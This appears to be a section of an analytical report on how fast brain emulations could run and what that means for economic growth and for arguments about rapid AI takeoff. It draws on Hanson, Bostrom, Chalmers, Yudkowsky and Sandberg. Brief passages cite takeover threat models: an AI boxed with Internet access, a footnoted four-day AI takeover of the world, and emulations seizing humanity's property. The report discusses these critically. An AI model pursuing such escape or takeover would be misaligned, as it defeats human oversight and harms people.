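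Hanson expects speeds to form clumps, because an emulation running at an unusual speed would have few people to talk to. In his book, each clump is about eight times faster than the one below it, which puts clumps at human speed, 8 times human speed, 64 times, 512 times and so on. The spacing is a rough guess, since Hanson used a ratio of 16 in a 2012 talk. Emulations from different clumps could still meet if the slower one moved temporarily to faster hardware.

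Very fast emulations would have to live close together, so Hanson places them in city centres, where land is expensive, and slower ones farther out. But he often places the very fastest at the edges. He may be thinking of emulations that work alone and have little need of neighbours.

### One boss in place of many

In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) describes a firm of 341 people in which each boss has four direct reports. It has 256 workers, 64 supervisors and 21 higher managers in three layers. Hanson then replaces the 21 managers with one emulation that runs 21 times faster than everyone else. This boss does as much thinking as the 21 managers did, at the same cost, but spends much less time in meetings because there are no other senior managers to meet.

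The boss would have about 20 subjective minutes per wall-clock hour for each of the 64 supervisors. A supervisor who sped up to the boss's pace for a 20-minute subjective meeting would be away from the team for less than a minute.

With four people reporting to each boss, the top n layers of a firm contain (4^n − 1)/3 managers. If one emulation has to do all their thinking, this is also the speed it needs relative to the workers:

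| Layers replaced | Managers replaced | Speed relative to workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | 341 | 341 |
| 10 | 349,525 | 349,525 |

Each extra layer requires about four times the speed, so even a million-fold speedup replaces only ten layers. A boss running at 341 times human speed would live through 200 subjective years in about seven months, and by then might be too set in its ways to keep the job. The firm could start again from a younger copy, but that copy would have to learn what its predecessor knew.

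### Speed and rank

Overcoming Bias predicts that fast emulations would have high status, because they would tend to be richer, win more arguments and hold the important jobs. If speeds cluster, these differences in status would become distinct classes. A slow emulation would struggle to hide its feelings from a fast one, which would have far more time to study its face. Hanson imagines a boss who owns much of the firm and can read his subordinates' emotions while hiding his own.

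Speed might also determine how many votes an emulation gets. One vote per emulation would work badly, because anyone could gain votes by making copies. Hanson considers weighting votes by speed, so that one emulation at S = 10 would have as many votes as ten copies at S = 1. He warns that enforcing this would require intrusive monitoring.

### Why everyone wouldn't run at top speed

If an hour of thought costs the same at any speed, there seems to be little reason to run slowly. The 341-person firm could do the same work with 16 workers, four supervisors and a boss, all running at 16 times human speed. That takes 21 emulations instead of 321, and about a fifteenth of the memory.

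Part of Hanson's answer is that fast emulations need expensive central land, even if their hardware costs no more per hour of thought. Many jobs also have a natural deadline, with little reward for finishing sooner. And a firm that needs 256 different skills can't always replace its workers with 16 faster ones.

The point about land is weak at low speeds, because emulations at S = 16 could talk across nearly 1,000 km. It matters only once that distance shrinks to the size of a city, at around S = 1,000. So the objection seems right up to about Hanson's norm, and his answer explains why most workers might run no faster. A boss 21 times faster than such workers would run at S = 21,000 and could talk comfortably only to people within about 700 metres.

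Another objection is that heat and communication delays make the cost of running an emulation rise faster than its speed. Hanson accepts this above a certain speed, where he expects the extra cost to keep rising until no further speedup is possible. On existing networks, the extra cost would start far below his million-fold limit.

Firms could still use fast bosses if speed carried a moderate premium. In one of the earlier cases for existing networks, tripling an emulation's speed made each subjective hour 2.6 times as expensive. If the 341-person firm paid that premium for its boss, its total cost would rise by about 10%, which better coordination might offset. Paying it for every worker would raise the cost by 160%. Firms facing a premium would therefore tend to reserve high speeds for a few jobs.

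### Why speed hardly affects growth

In Hanson's scenario the economy doubles about once a month, but he writes that the ability of emulations to run faster than humans "should not much increase growth". He thinks the main cause is that factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. Today a firm can buy more machines within months, but a new worker takes about 20 years to raise and train. Each extra machine per worker adds less to output than the last, so the slow supply of people holds back growth.

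Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), turns this into a model. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The economy can consume its output or use it to make more K, M or machine workers.

The paper has no variable for speed, but adding one is easy. If N emulations each run at speed S, they supply

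L = N × S

subjective hours of labour per wall-clock hour. If the hardware for one real-time emulation costs P, then with cost proportional to speed the whole workforce costs

N × (P × S) = P × L

Output and cost depend on the number of emulations, N, and their speed, S, only through total labour, L. A thousand emulations at S = 1 supply the same labour at the same cost as one at S = 1,000. Changing S without changing total spending therefore affects neither output nor growth.

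The growth rate comes from what the economy can produce. Hanson takes α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1% a year, the human population growing by 1.5% and computer prices halving every two years, or falling at a continuous rate of about 35%. With human labour only, growth is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year

When machines can do all the work, labour's 0.25 joins the 0.02 for computers:

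(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year

The economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, for two reasons. Workers get cheaper as fast as computers do, and output can now buy more labour, which produces more output.

By contrast, if minds could be sped up but not copied, growth would rise only temporarily. In the same model, if every human worker became 1,000 times faster at no cost, output would rise about 36-fold as capital caught up, and growth would then return to 4.3% a year.

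### When thinking time does matter

In the model, new capital is ready for use at once. In practice, somebody has to plan a factory before anyone can build it, and faster emulations would finish the planning sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy needs 30 days of physical work to duplicate itself, plus 1,000 subjective hours of decisions that must be made one after another.

| Speed | Time spent deciding | Doubling time |
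|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 days | 72 days |
| 5 | 8 days | 38 days |
| 100 | 10 hours | 30.4 days |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 30.0 days |

Raising S from 1 to 5 nearly doubles the growth rate, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds about 1%. Once decisions take much less time than physical work, more speed hardly matters. The effect would be larger if fast researchers also found ways to shorten the physical work.

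### Where the one-month figure comes from

The 2001 model gives a doubling time of 18 months, and raising each input's share by 20% brings it below six months. But the one-month figure in *The Age of Em* comes from two other arguments, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in his criticism of the book on Econlib.

Hanson concludes that present manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months. One argument for this starts from a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, the printer would need about five weeks.

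The other argument extends a historical pattern. According to Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting era and every 900 years in the farming era, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. Hanson writes that another such jump would shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. His working figure of one month is towards the fast end of that range.

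Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds no strong reason to expect eras of growth to follow a regular pattern, but treats Hanson's projection as a reasonable best guess if they do.

### Doubts about such growth

Caplan finds the historical argument worthless and thinks the printer argument ignores hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, other regulation, natural resources and any task that emulations turn out to do badly. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In a later post on Econlib, he predicts that the economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month.

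In the comments, Elias Hakansson argued that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that an economy could plausibly double its supply of these every month. Yudkowsky asked which part of the infrastructure no technology could double within a year. One reader wondered what such an economy would produce, and Hanson answered that it would mostly make what emulations need to keep running, such as computers, energy and cooling.

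A 3D printer is a poor model of an economy because other industries have to supply its plastic, electronics and power. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) instead uses US data on what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs. It assumes that AI and robots do all the work with present production methods, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Allowing for construction delays and costlier mining and energy, it estimates that the economy would double in about 14 months with factories staffed around the clock, or nine months with no downtime. If people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

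Caplan's limit of one doubling a year is therefore close to what present technology might allow, but Hanson's one-month doubling is about 14 times faster than the 14-month estimate. Better manufacturing could narrow that gap. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical labour could double in about a year with current physical technology, and suggests that it might eventually double in days or weeks, but only with nanotechnology.

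The same data support Hanson's view that speed matters little. In the 2026 calculation, construction and delivery delays lower growth from 70% to 59% a year. Even if those delays were all thinking time, and infinitely fast minds eliminated them, the doubling time would fall only from 14 months to 12.

The number of emulations would probably grow more slowly than the number of AI workers in that calculation, who each need about 10^15 operations per second. The event-driven emulation in this report needs about 320 times as many. Data centres account for 0.5% of output in the central case, so keeping the same growth rate with 320 times the computing per worker would take more than the economy's entire output. The economy would have to grow far more slowly until emulations became cheaper.

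Economists who study AI and growth disagree widely. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* reports that standard models allow anything from slower growth to permanently faster growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against explosive growth, usually defined as growth of 30% a year, or a doubling every two to three years. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but finds no grounds for high confidence that explosive growth will happen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has the resources for an economy like today's but 30 times larger. At one doubling a month, Hanson's economy would reach that size in five months.

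### The scenario with a ceiling of 5 or 100

The table covers two hypothetical cases, in which emulations could run at most 5 or at most 100 times human speed. It keeps Hanson's doubling time of one month and his ratio of eight between speed classes.

| | Ceiling of 5 | Ceiling of 100 | Hanson's norm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective time in which the economy doubles | 5 months | 8 years | 83 years |
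| Wall-clock time for five subjective years of work | 1 year | 18 days | 1.8 days |
| Wall-clock time for a full day off | 4.8 hours | 14 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Greatest distance for comfortable talk | 3,000 km | 150 km | 15 km |
| Speed classes, counting human speed | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If emulations can run at most 5 times human speed, there are no speed classes above human speed, because the next class would be at 8 times. Slower classes are still possible, but they don't make an hour of thought cheaper. A ceiling of 100 times human speed allows classes at 1, 8 and 64. If everyone could afford the top speed, though, most might choose it, and speed would then be a poor indicator of rank.

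Both ceilings rule out the norm of 1,000, but emulations may still be able to fit a career into one doubling of the economy, which is the reason for the norm. If the economy doubled every 14 months, a century-long career would fit into one doubling at a speed of only about 85. A ceiling of 100 allows that, so emulations could have the stable careers that Hanson describes. With a ceiling of 5 they could not, unless the economy took at least 20 years to double, which is longer than it takes today.

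City centres lose their special value for fast emulations, which can talk comfortably across 150 km at S = 100, farther than most cities extend, and across a continent at S = 5. Emulations might still gather in cities for other reasons. Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) predicts a few dense cities, partly because commuting would cost less.

Managers could run faster than their workers only if the workers ran below the speed ceiling. If workers ran at human speed, a boss at S = 5 could replace the top two layers of the 341-person firm, and one at S = 85 could replace all 85 managers and supervisors. But if workers already ran at the ceiling to save memory, the boss couldn't run any faster than they did.

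Some of Caplan's worries also shrink at lower speeds. He suggests that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the risk would be around 40% per calendar year. That requires about 100 generations per calendar year, or 2,500 subjective years if a generation lasts 25 years. At S = 100, only four generations pass in a calendar year, and the risk is about 2%. At S = 5, it is about 0.1%.

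Emulations can be copied and put to work at any speed. In his talk, Hanson describes a plumber who starts each day by splitting into 1,000 copies. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the survivor remembers a leisurely day. Copies could also replace fast leisure, because an employer who wants a job covered around the clock can start a rested copy when the first one gets tired.

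Copying can't replace speed in training, because someone has to learn a skill before anyone can copy it. A course of six subjective months takes about 36 days at S = 5. In an economy that doubled every month, some of what the trainee learned might be out of date by the end of the course. At S = 100 the course takes less than two days.

Hanson's prediction of low wages also holds as well at S = 5 as at S = 1,000, because an employer can hire another copy if one asks for more. He expects wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once emulations of 1,000 people compete for jobs. The prediction depends instead on the price of a subjective hour. At the 2026 memo's figure of $40,000 an hour, an emulation costs 200 times as much as a senior knowledge worker, so few employers would copy anyone for ordinary work until that price had fallen a long way.

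## What speed changes in arguments about rapid takeoff

In Hanson's growth model, only total hours of labour count, so a thousand emulations are worth as much as one that runs a thousand times faster. Arguments about takeoff, the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, usually treat research differently, because discoveries build on earlier ones and a researcher who thinks faster may therefore get further than a larger team. If so, fast emulations could make decades of progress in months.

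### From fast thinking to fast progress

In another part of the passage that Milan quotes from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, he writes, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic holds if the work consists entirely of thinking. A four-hour afternoon at S = 10,000 lasts 40,000 subjective hours, more than the 8,000 hours that a four-year PhD takes at 2,000 hours a year.

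An emulation would need far less speed to do decades of thinking in months. It would do twenty years of thinking in six months at S = 40, and thirty years in three months at S = 120.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates two processes that could drive a takeoff. In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which design still better ones. In a speed explosion, they design faster computers and then run on them. Suppose that each doubling of computer speed takes two subjective years of design work. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total is

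2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Chalmers traces this argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. He says a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa, and he doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. Physical limits would stop the series before it reached infinity, but he thinks both speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level.

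The series converges only if every part of the design cycle gets faster. If factory work takes up a tenth of the first two-year design cycle, about ten weeks, and never gets faster, then every doubling takes at least ten weeks. The ten doublings from human speed to about 1,000 times human speed would then take 5.6 years instead of just under four.

Yudkowsky later gave up the hardware version of the argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, and he thinks an AI would spread to existing computers rather than wait for new chip factories. He finds it improbable that hardware speed will be "a key ongoing factor". Yet he argues in detail in the same report that science benefits more from extra time than from extra people.

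### One fast researcher or a thousand copies

Yudkowsky describes time as "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Intel hasn't doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, which suggests to him that its most valuable discoveries depend on ones it has yet to make. He also thinks the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had many more scientists. He admits he has only a distant grasp of most fields.

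Economists often represent this with an exponent. In the research model that *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses, technology improves at a rate that depends on research effort raised to a power. If N researchers achieve N^a times as much as one, with a below 1, then each extra researcher adds less than the last. Running the whole group at speedup S takes it through S years of research per calendar year, so

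research per year = S × N^a

The table compares four ways to use hardware that supplies 1,000 subjective hours per wall-clock hour. One researcher at human speed counts as 1.

| Arrangement | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at S = 1 | 5.6 | 32 | 180 |
| 100 copies at S = 10 | 32 | 100 | 320 |
| 10 copies at S = 100 | 180 | 320 | 560 |
| 1 emulation at S = 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

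Nobody knows the right value of a. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites an estimate of 0.32 for the US economy, but that figure is the ratio of a to another parameter, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so it doesn't determine a. Running an emulation faster doesn't prevent ideas from getting harder to find. The emulation at S = 1,000 does a thousand years of one person's research, but the later years will yield less if the easiest discoveries come first.

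The figures in the table also depend on a subjective hour costing the same at every speed. In one of the earlier cases for existing networks, tripling an emulation's speed made each subjective hour 2.6 times as expensive. On a fixed budget, the owner could then run only about an eighth as many emulations. The group's output would rise by 7% at a = 0.5 and fall by 29% at a = 0.7. Paying for speed is therefore worthwhile only where it adds little to the cost of a subjective hour or where parallel work is very inefficient.

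One long-lived researcher may also be worth less than the formula implies. One person knows only a few fields well, has nobody to point out mistakes and, at S = 1,000, might become set in their ways within calendar months. A small group of fast emulations might work better than one, even though it scores lower in the table.

Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess match against a team of more than 50,000 people, played over the internet, is a rough test of one mind against many. Four young stars and a fifth master advised the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves, although the team played far better than its best individual members. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and notes that this substantially weakens the evidence. The match also pitted exceptional talent against ordinary players, whereas copies of one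 emulation would all be equally good.

Poor scaling may come from how people organise science rather than from science itself. Yudkowsky favours this explanation and thinks a single AI spreading onto more hardware might avoid the problem. Emulations would avoid only part of it, because copying a trained researcher saves years of schooling, but the copies would still have to explain their ideas in words and might still compete for credit.

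### A ceiling on parallel research

The economist Phil Trammell thinks a simple exponent overstates how much large teams can do. In the growth model by Charles Jones that most work on AI and growth relies on, adding enough researchers at once can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell argues on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* that this "just can't be right". His example is an assembly line. More engineers can improve the line faster, but there is a limit to how much they can improve it in five minutes, however many there are.

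He attributes the ceiling to slow communication between brains. Each person only faintly understands what the others are doing, so a large project is hard to divide. Language, writing and the internet have eased this limit, and he thinks AI could ease it much faster, because one large artificial mind might replace several separate ones. The Jones model could therefore be too pessimistic about AI as well as too optimistic.

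Emulations can't easily use that remedy, since nobody knows how to merge several human brains into one. Speeding up every member of a team by a factor of S raises the ceiling in another way, because the team can then do the most it could achieve in one subjective week in 1/S of a wall-clock week.

Some recent takeoff arguments depend much more on the number of AI researchers than on their speed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that AI progress will accelerate because it will be possible to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. A scenario in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts with 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking at 30 times human speed, and ends with 30 million at 120 times. Under the formula with a = 0.5, the extra copies multiply research 32-fold and the extra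 speed only fourfold. If there is a hard ceiling on the gains from adding copies, the last few million might add almost nothing.

Emulations could not fill these roles on foreseeable hardware. If each real-time emulation needs 20,000 H100s, 30,000 of them would need 600 million. Running them at 30 times human speed would take at least 18 billion. The 2026 memo on emulation and AI uses a forecast that the world's entire stock of chips will be equivalent to 100 million H100s at the end of 2027.

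### Waiting for experiments

Sandberg listed seven things that might limit how fast an intelligence could improve itself. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes the list to rebut the case against an intelligence explosion. The list includes hardware, bandwidth and signal delay, which for an emulation limit how fast it can run. It also includes gathering empirical information, which limits how much an emulation can achieve at a given speed.

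If waiting for experiments, deliveries or factories takes up a share f of a project at human speed, and thinking takes up the rest, then speeding up the thinking makes the whole project faster by a factor of

gain = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / S)

This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting as the part that doesn't speed up.

| Share of time spent waiting | S = 5 | S = 100 | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
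| None | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If waiting takes up 10% of a project's original time, raising S from 100 to 1,000,000 makes the project only 9% faster. Fitting twenty years of research into six months requires a 40-fold speedup, which is impossible at any emulation speed if waiting takes up more than 2.5% of the original time.

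Researchers in some fields have to wait much more than those in others. Yudkowsky puts theoretical mathematics at one extreme, because it is limited almost entirely by the speed of thought. He puts particle physics and astronomy at the other, because researchers schedule every minute on their accelerators and telescopes. He writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer would make them more frustrated about telescope time.

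He argues that most fields are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night, and if instruments were the bottleneck, researchers would keep them running. But this shows only that instruments have some spare time. An instrument in constant use for eight hours a day can do at most three times as much work around the clock. Beyond that, faster researchers would need more instruments, and each experiment would still take as long as before.

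Waiting time is also easy to miss when researchers have other work to do. Suppose each experiment lasts three months, and researchers spend that time analysing the previous one. Nobody is idle, so f seems to be zero. At S = 1,000 the analysis takes about two hours, but results still arrive only every three months, so the project isn't any faster. f should therefore include all the time taken by experiments that must run one after another, even if researchers are busy during it.

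AI research has waits of this kind too. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that training a leading AI model takes about three months, and that chip production probably has the longest delays. At S = 1,000, a three-month training run lasts 250 subjective years.

### Ways to wait less

One reply is that researchers could simulate experiments instead of performing them. If simulation cut waiting from 10% of a project to 1%, the gain at S = 1,000 would rise from about 10 to 91. But the computer running the simulation doesn't speed up with the emulation, so the simulation must be much quicker than the real experiment, as well as accurate, to help. Psychological research on emulations is an unusually good case because the subjects can run as fast as the researchers.

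Fast researchers could also choose to work in fields that need fewer experiments, such as mathematics, theory and some kinds of software. Those fields would advance quickly, but a new drug or chip would still need physical tests. The researchers might also learn more from existing data, or plan their experiments carefully enough to need fewer.

Yudkowsky also replies that faster instruments are of limited value today because slow human brains have to use them. Once thinking was fast, instruments would become the bottleneck and attract more investment. He concedes that building new equipment takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so this investment wouldn't remove the delay at first.

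Yudkowsky suggests imagining "a high-speed human civilization trapped inside a box with Internet access", which would put all its effort into finding quicker ways to act on the world. He argues that if thought alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology might follow soon after. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but molecular nanotechnology hasn't followed. AlphaFold also learned from structures that people had spent decades measuring in laboratories, so thought alone didn't solve the problem. AlphaFold's history is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's example, because he was imagining such predictions in the hands of a mind far more capable than any human.

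In a footnote, he pictures an AI complaining that its four-day takeover of the world included 20,000 subjective years of waiting for custom proteins. That is a speedup of about 1.8 million. The AI spends almost all of its subjective time waiting, and a mind a thousand times slower would receive its proteins on the same day.

### Spare hardware and sudden arrival

The first emulations would be slow if people built them as soon as computers could barely run one. If people built them later, when computers were much more powerful, the first emulations could be numerous or fast from the start. Salamon (2011) makes this point about AI, arguing that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run an AI far above human speed by the time someone has designed it.

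Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examine the common argument that cheap computing power will lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades. Sandberg's blog post about the paper, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), considers what happens if software takes longer. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, so they can't add many copies or much speed until hardware improves. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, more computing power is available than the AI needs, a "hardware overhang", and a sharp takeoff can follow. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. He adds that overhang could also affect emulations if neuroscience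 delayed them.

Sandberg's 2014 model estimates how likely that is. An emulation needs enough computing power, a way to scan a whole brain and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Each simulated scenario draws a date for each requirement, and emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates. The table shows which requirement came last, using two sets of historical data on computing power.

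| Last to arrive | Main data | Older data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% |

Sandberg warns that these percentages depend heavily on the model. He had to guess how long the neuroscience would take, and changing only the computing data changed which technology most often came last.

Sandberg then calculates how many emulations a million dollars' worth of computing could run when the first one arrives. If computing came last, the answer is between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because the model gives projects budgets of a million to a billion dollars. If scanning or neuroscience came last, the results cluster below a thousand, but a quarter of scenarios reach several billion and a tenth reach 10^16. The most extreme cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a late breakthrough, and he is unsure how seriously to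 take them.

The order in which computing, neuroscience and scanning become good enough for emulation also affects how much warning people would get. If computing came last, researchers would already have emulated small animals, and people could see that a human emulation needed only more hardware. If neuroscience came last, the breakthrough could follow years of apparent failure, when few people were watching. If scanning came last, the first few brains scanned might become the templates for a large population of copies.

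Developments since 2014 make the sudden case look more likely. Clusters of 100,000 H100s already exceed what the example model needs with event-driven updating, but nobody has scanned a human brain in enough detail to emulate it or worked out all the rules by which synapses change. If a much more detailed model is necessary, computing power could still be the last requirement met.

Even so, a breakthrough today would bring only a modest overhang. The memo's forecast is 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. If each emulation needed 20,000 of them, 1% of the total could run 20 emulations at roughly human speed. Scanning would also give some warning, because scanning a human brain in one year would require about 16,000 microscopes by the memo's estimate. The overhang would grow with every year that hardware improved and the other technologies did not.

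Spare hardware is also easier to turn into copies than into speed, since copies can run on separate machines. Suppose an owner has a thousand times the hardware that one real-time emulation needs, and a = 0.5. If communication delays cap S at 5, the best use is 200 emulations at that speed, which do about 71 times as much research as one person. With a cap of 100, ten emulations do about 320 times as much. Research can therefore jump suddenly without very fast emulations, but the jump is smaller.

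### Fast emulations as a safety plan

Some people hope emulation could make a takeoff safer. Researchers would scan a few people whose judgement others trust, copy them, and run the copies fast while society decided how to handle advanced AI. The 2026 memo concludes that this plan would not work.

The memo's first reason is timing. The author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but doesn't expect human emulation by then. Advanced AI could then speed up the remaining research, but the waiting-time problem would still apply, because growing neurons, testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain are physical steps that take time. The author thinks they would take at least about six months, and more likely over a year.

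The second reason is that an hour of an emulation's thought costs, by the memo's estimate, 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a human expert's. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

The third is speed. At the memo's limit of five times human speed, a six-month critical period gives an emulation two and a half subjective years. The fleet would cost about $175 million over those six months, which a government could afford for one or two exceptionally trusted people. But the same money would hire about 840 human experts at $200 an hour. If a = 0.5, they would do about 29 times as much research as one expert, while the emulation would do five times as much. So the plan makes sense only if those few people have something that hundreds of other experts can't replace. At S = 100 the emulation would have 50 subjective years, and if the cost stayed the same,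 it would do more research than the experts.

The memo also argues that the emulation might not be the person everyone trusted. Scanning destroys the brain, so the original has to die first. Small errors in the rules for learning might change the emulation's personality as a drug would, and testing for such changes takes time. The memo adds that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and have put more work into making it safe. That comparison is less clear for an emulation, because its owner could record every simulated neuron. However, nobody yet knows how to read a person's intentions from such a record.

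The memo's most favourable case is a worldwide moratorium on AI development that lasts long enough for emulations to arrive. Suppose that they take T months to build, and that funding the work now would save Δ months. The saving matters only if the moratorium would have collapsed in exactly that gap. If the risk of collapse is the same every month, the chance of this is at most

Δ / (e × T) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

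where 0.3 months is the memo's estimate of what $100 million would save. A stable moratorium would also reduce the need for speed, because people thinking at the ordinary rate would have more time too.

Sandberg defended a related hope in his 2010 post. He thought emulations had an advantage over other AI in docility and friendliness, and suggested developing them sooner by working harder on scanning and neuroscience. His plan relies on emulations being slow at first, not on running trusted people at high speed. He argued that if emulations arrived early, when computers could barely run them, the takeoff would be gradual and people would have "more time to try".

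He also saw that it could fail if neuroscience held emulation back, because hardware would accumulate in the meantime and emulations would arrive as suddenly as late AI. He was responding to the possibility that AI would remain stuck for lack of ideas, which recent rapid progress has made much less likely.

### The speeds that the arguments need

The table lists the speed that each argument needs, along with its other main requirement.

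| Argument | Speed needed | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's early, gradual emulation | 1 or less | Emulation arrives before other human-level AI |
| Sudden jump from spare hardware | 1, if copies are enough | Scanning or neuroscience arrives well after computing power |
| Trusted people in a six-month critical period | 5 for 2.5 subjective years, 100 for 50 | Emulations are faithful and arrive in time |
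| Scenario in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | 30, rising to 120 | Tens of thousands of copies at the start, and millions later |
| Decades of research in a few months | 40 to 120, or more with any waiting | Waiting takes up less than about 1 to 2.5% of the time |
| Nearly the full gain on a project with 10% waiting | 100 | A ninefold gain is enough |
| One researcher doing the work-hours of 1,000 | 1,000 | The work is nearly all thought, and one person can do it |
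| Bostrom's PhD thesis in an afternoon | 2,000 at least (he assumes 10,000) | The thesis needs no experiments |
| Bostrom's millennium of work in a day | 1 million | No waiting, and hardware close to physical limits |
| Speed explosion described by Chalmers | Starts at 1 and keeps doubling | Chip design and production speed up as much as thought |
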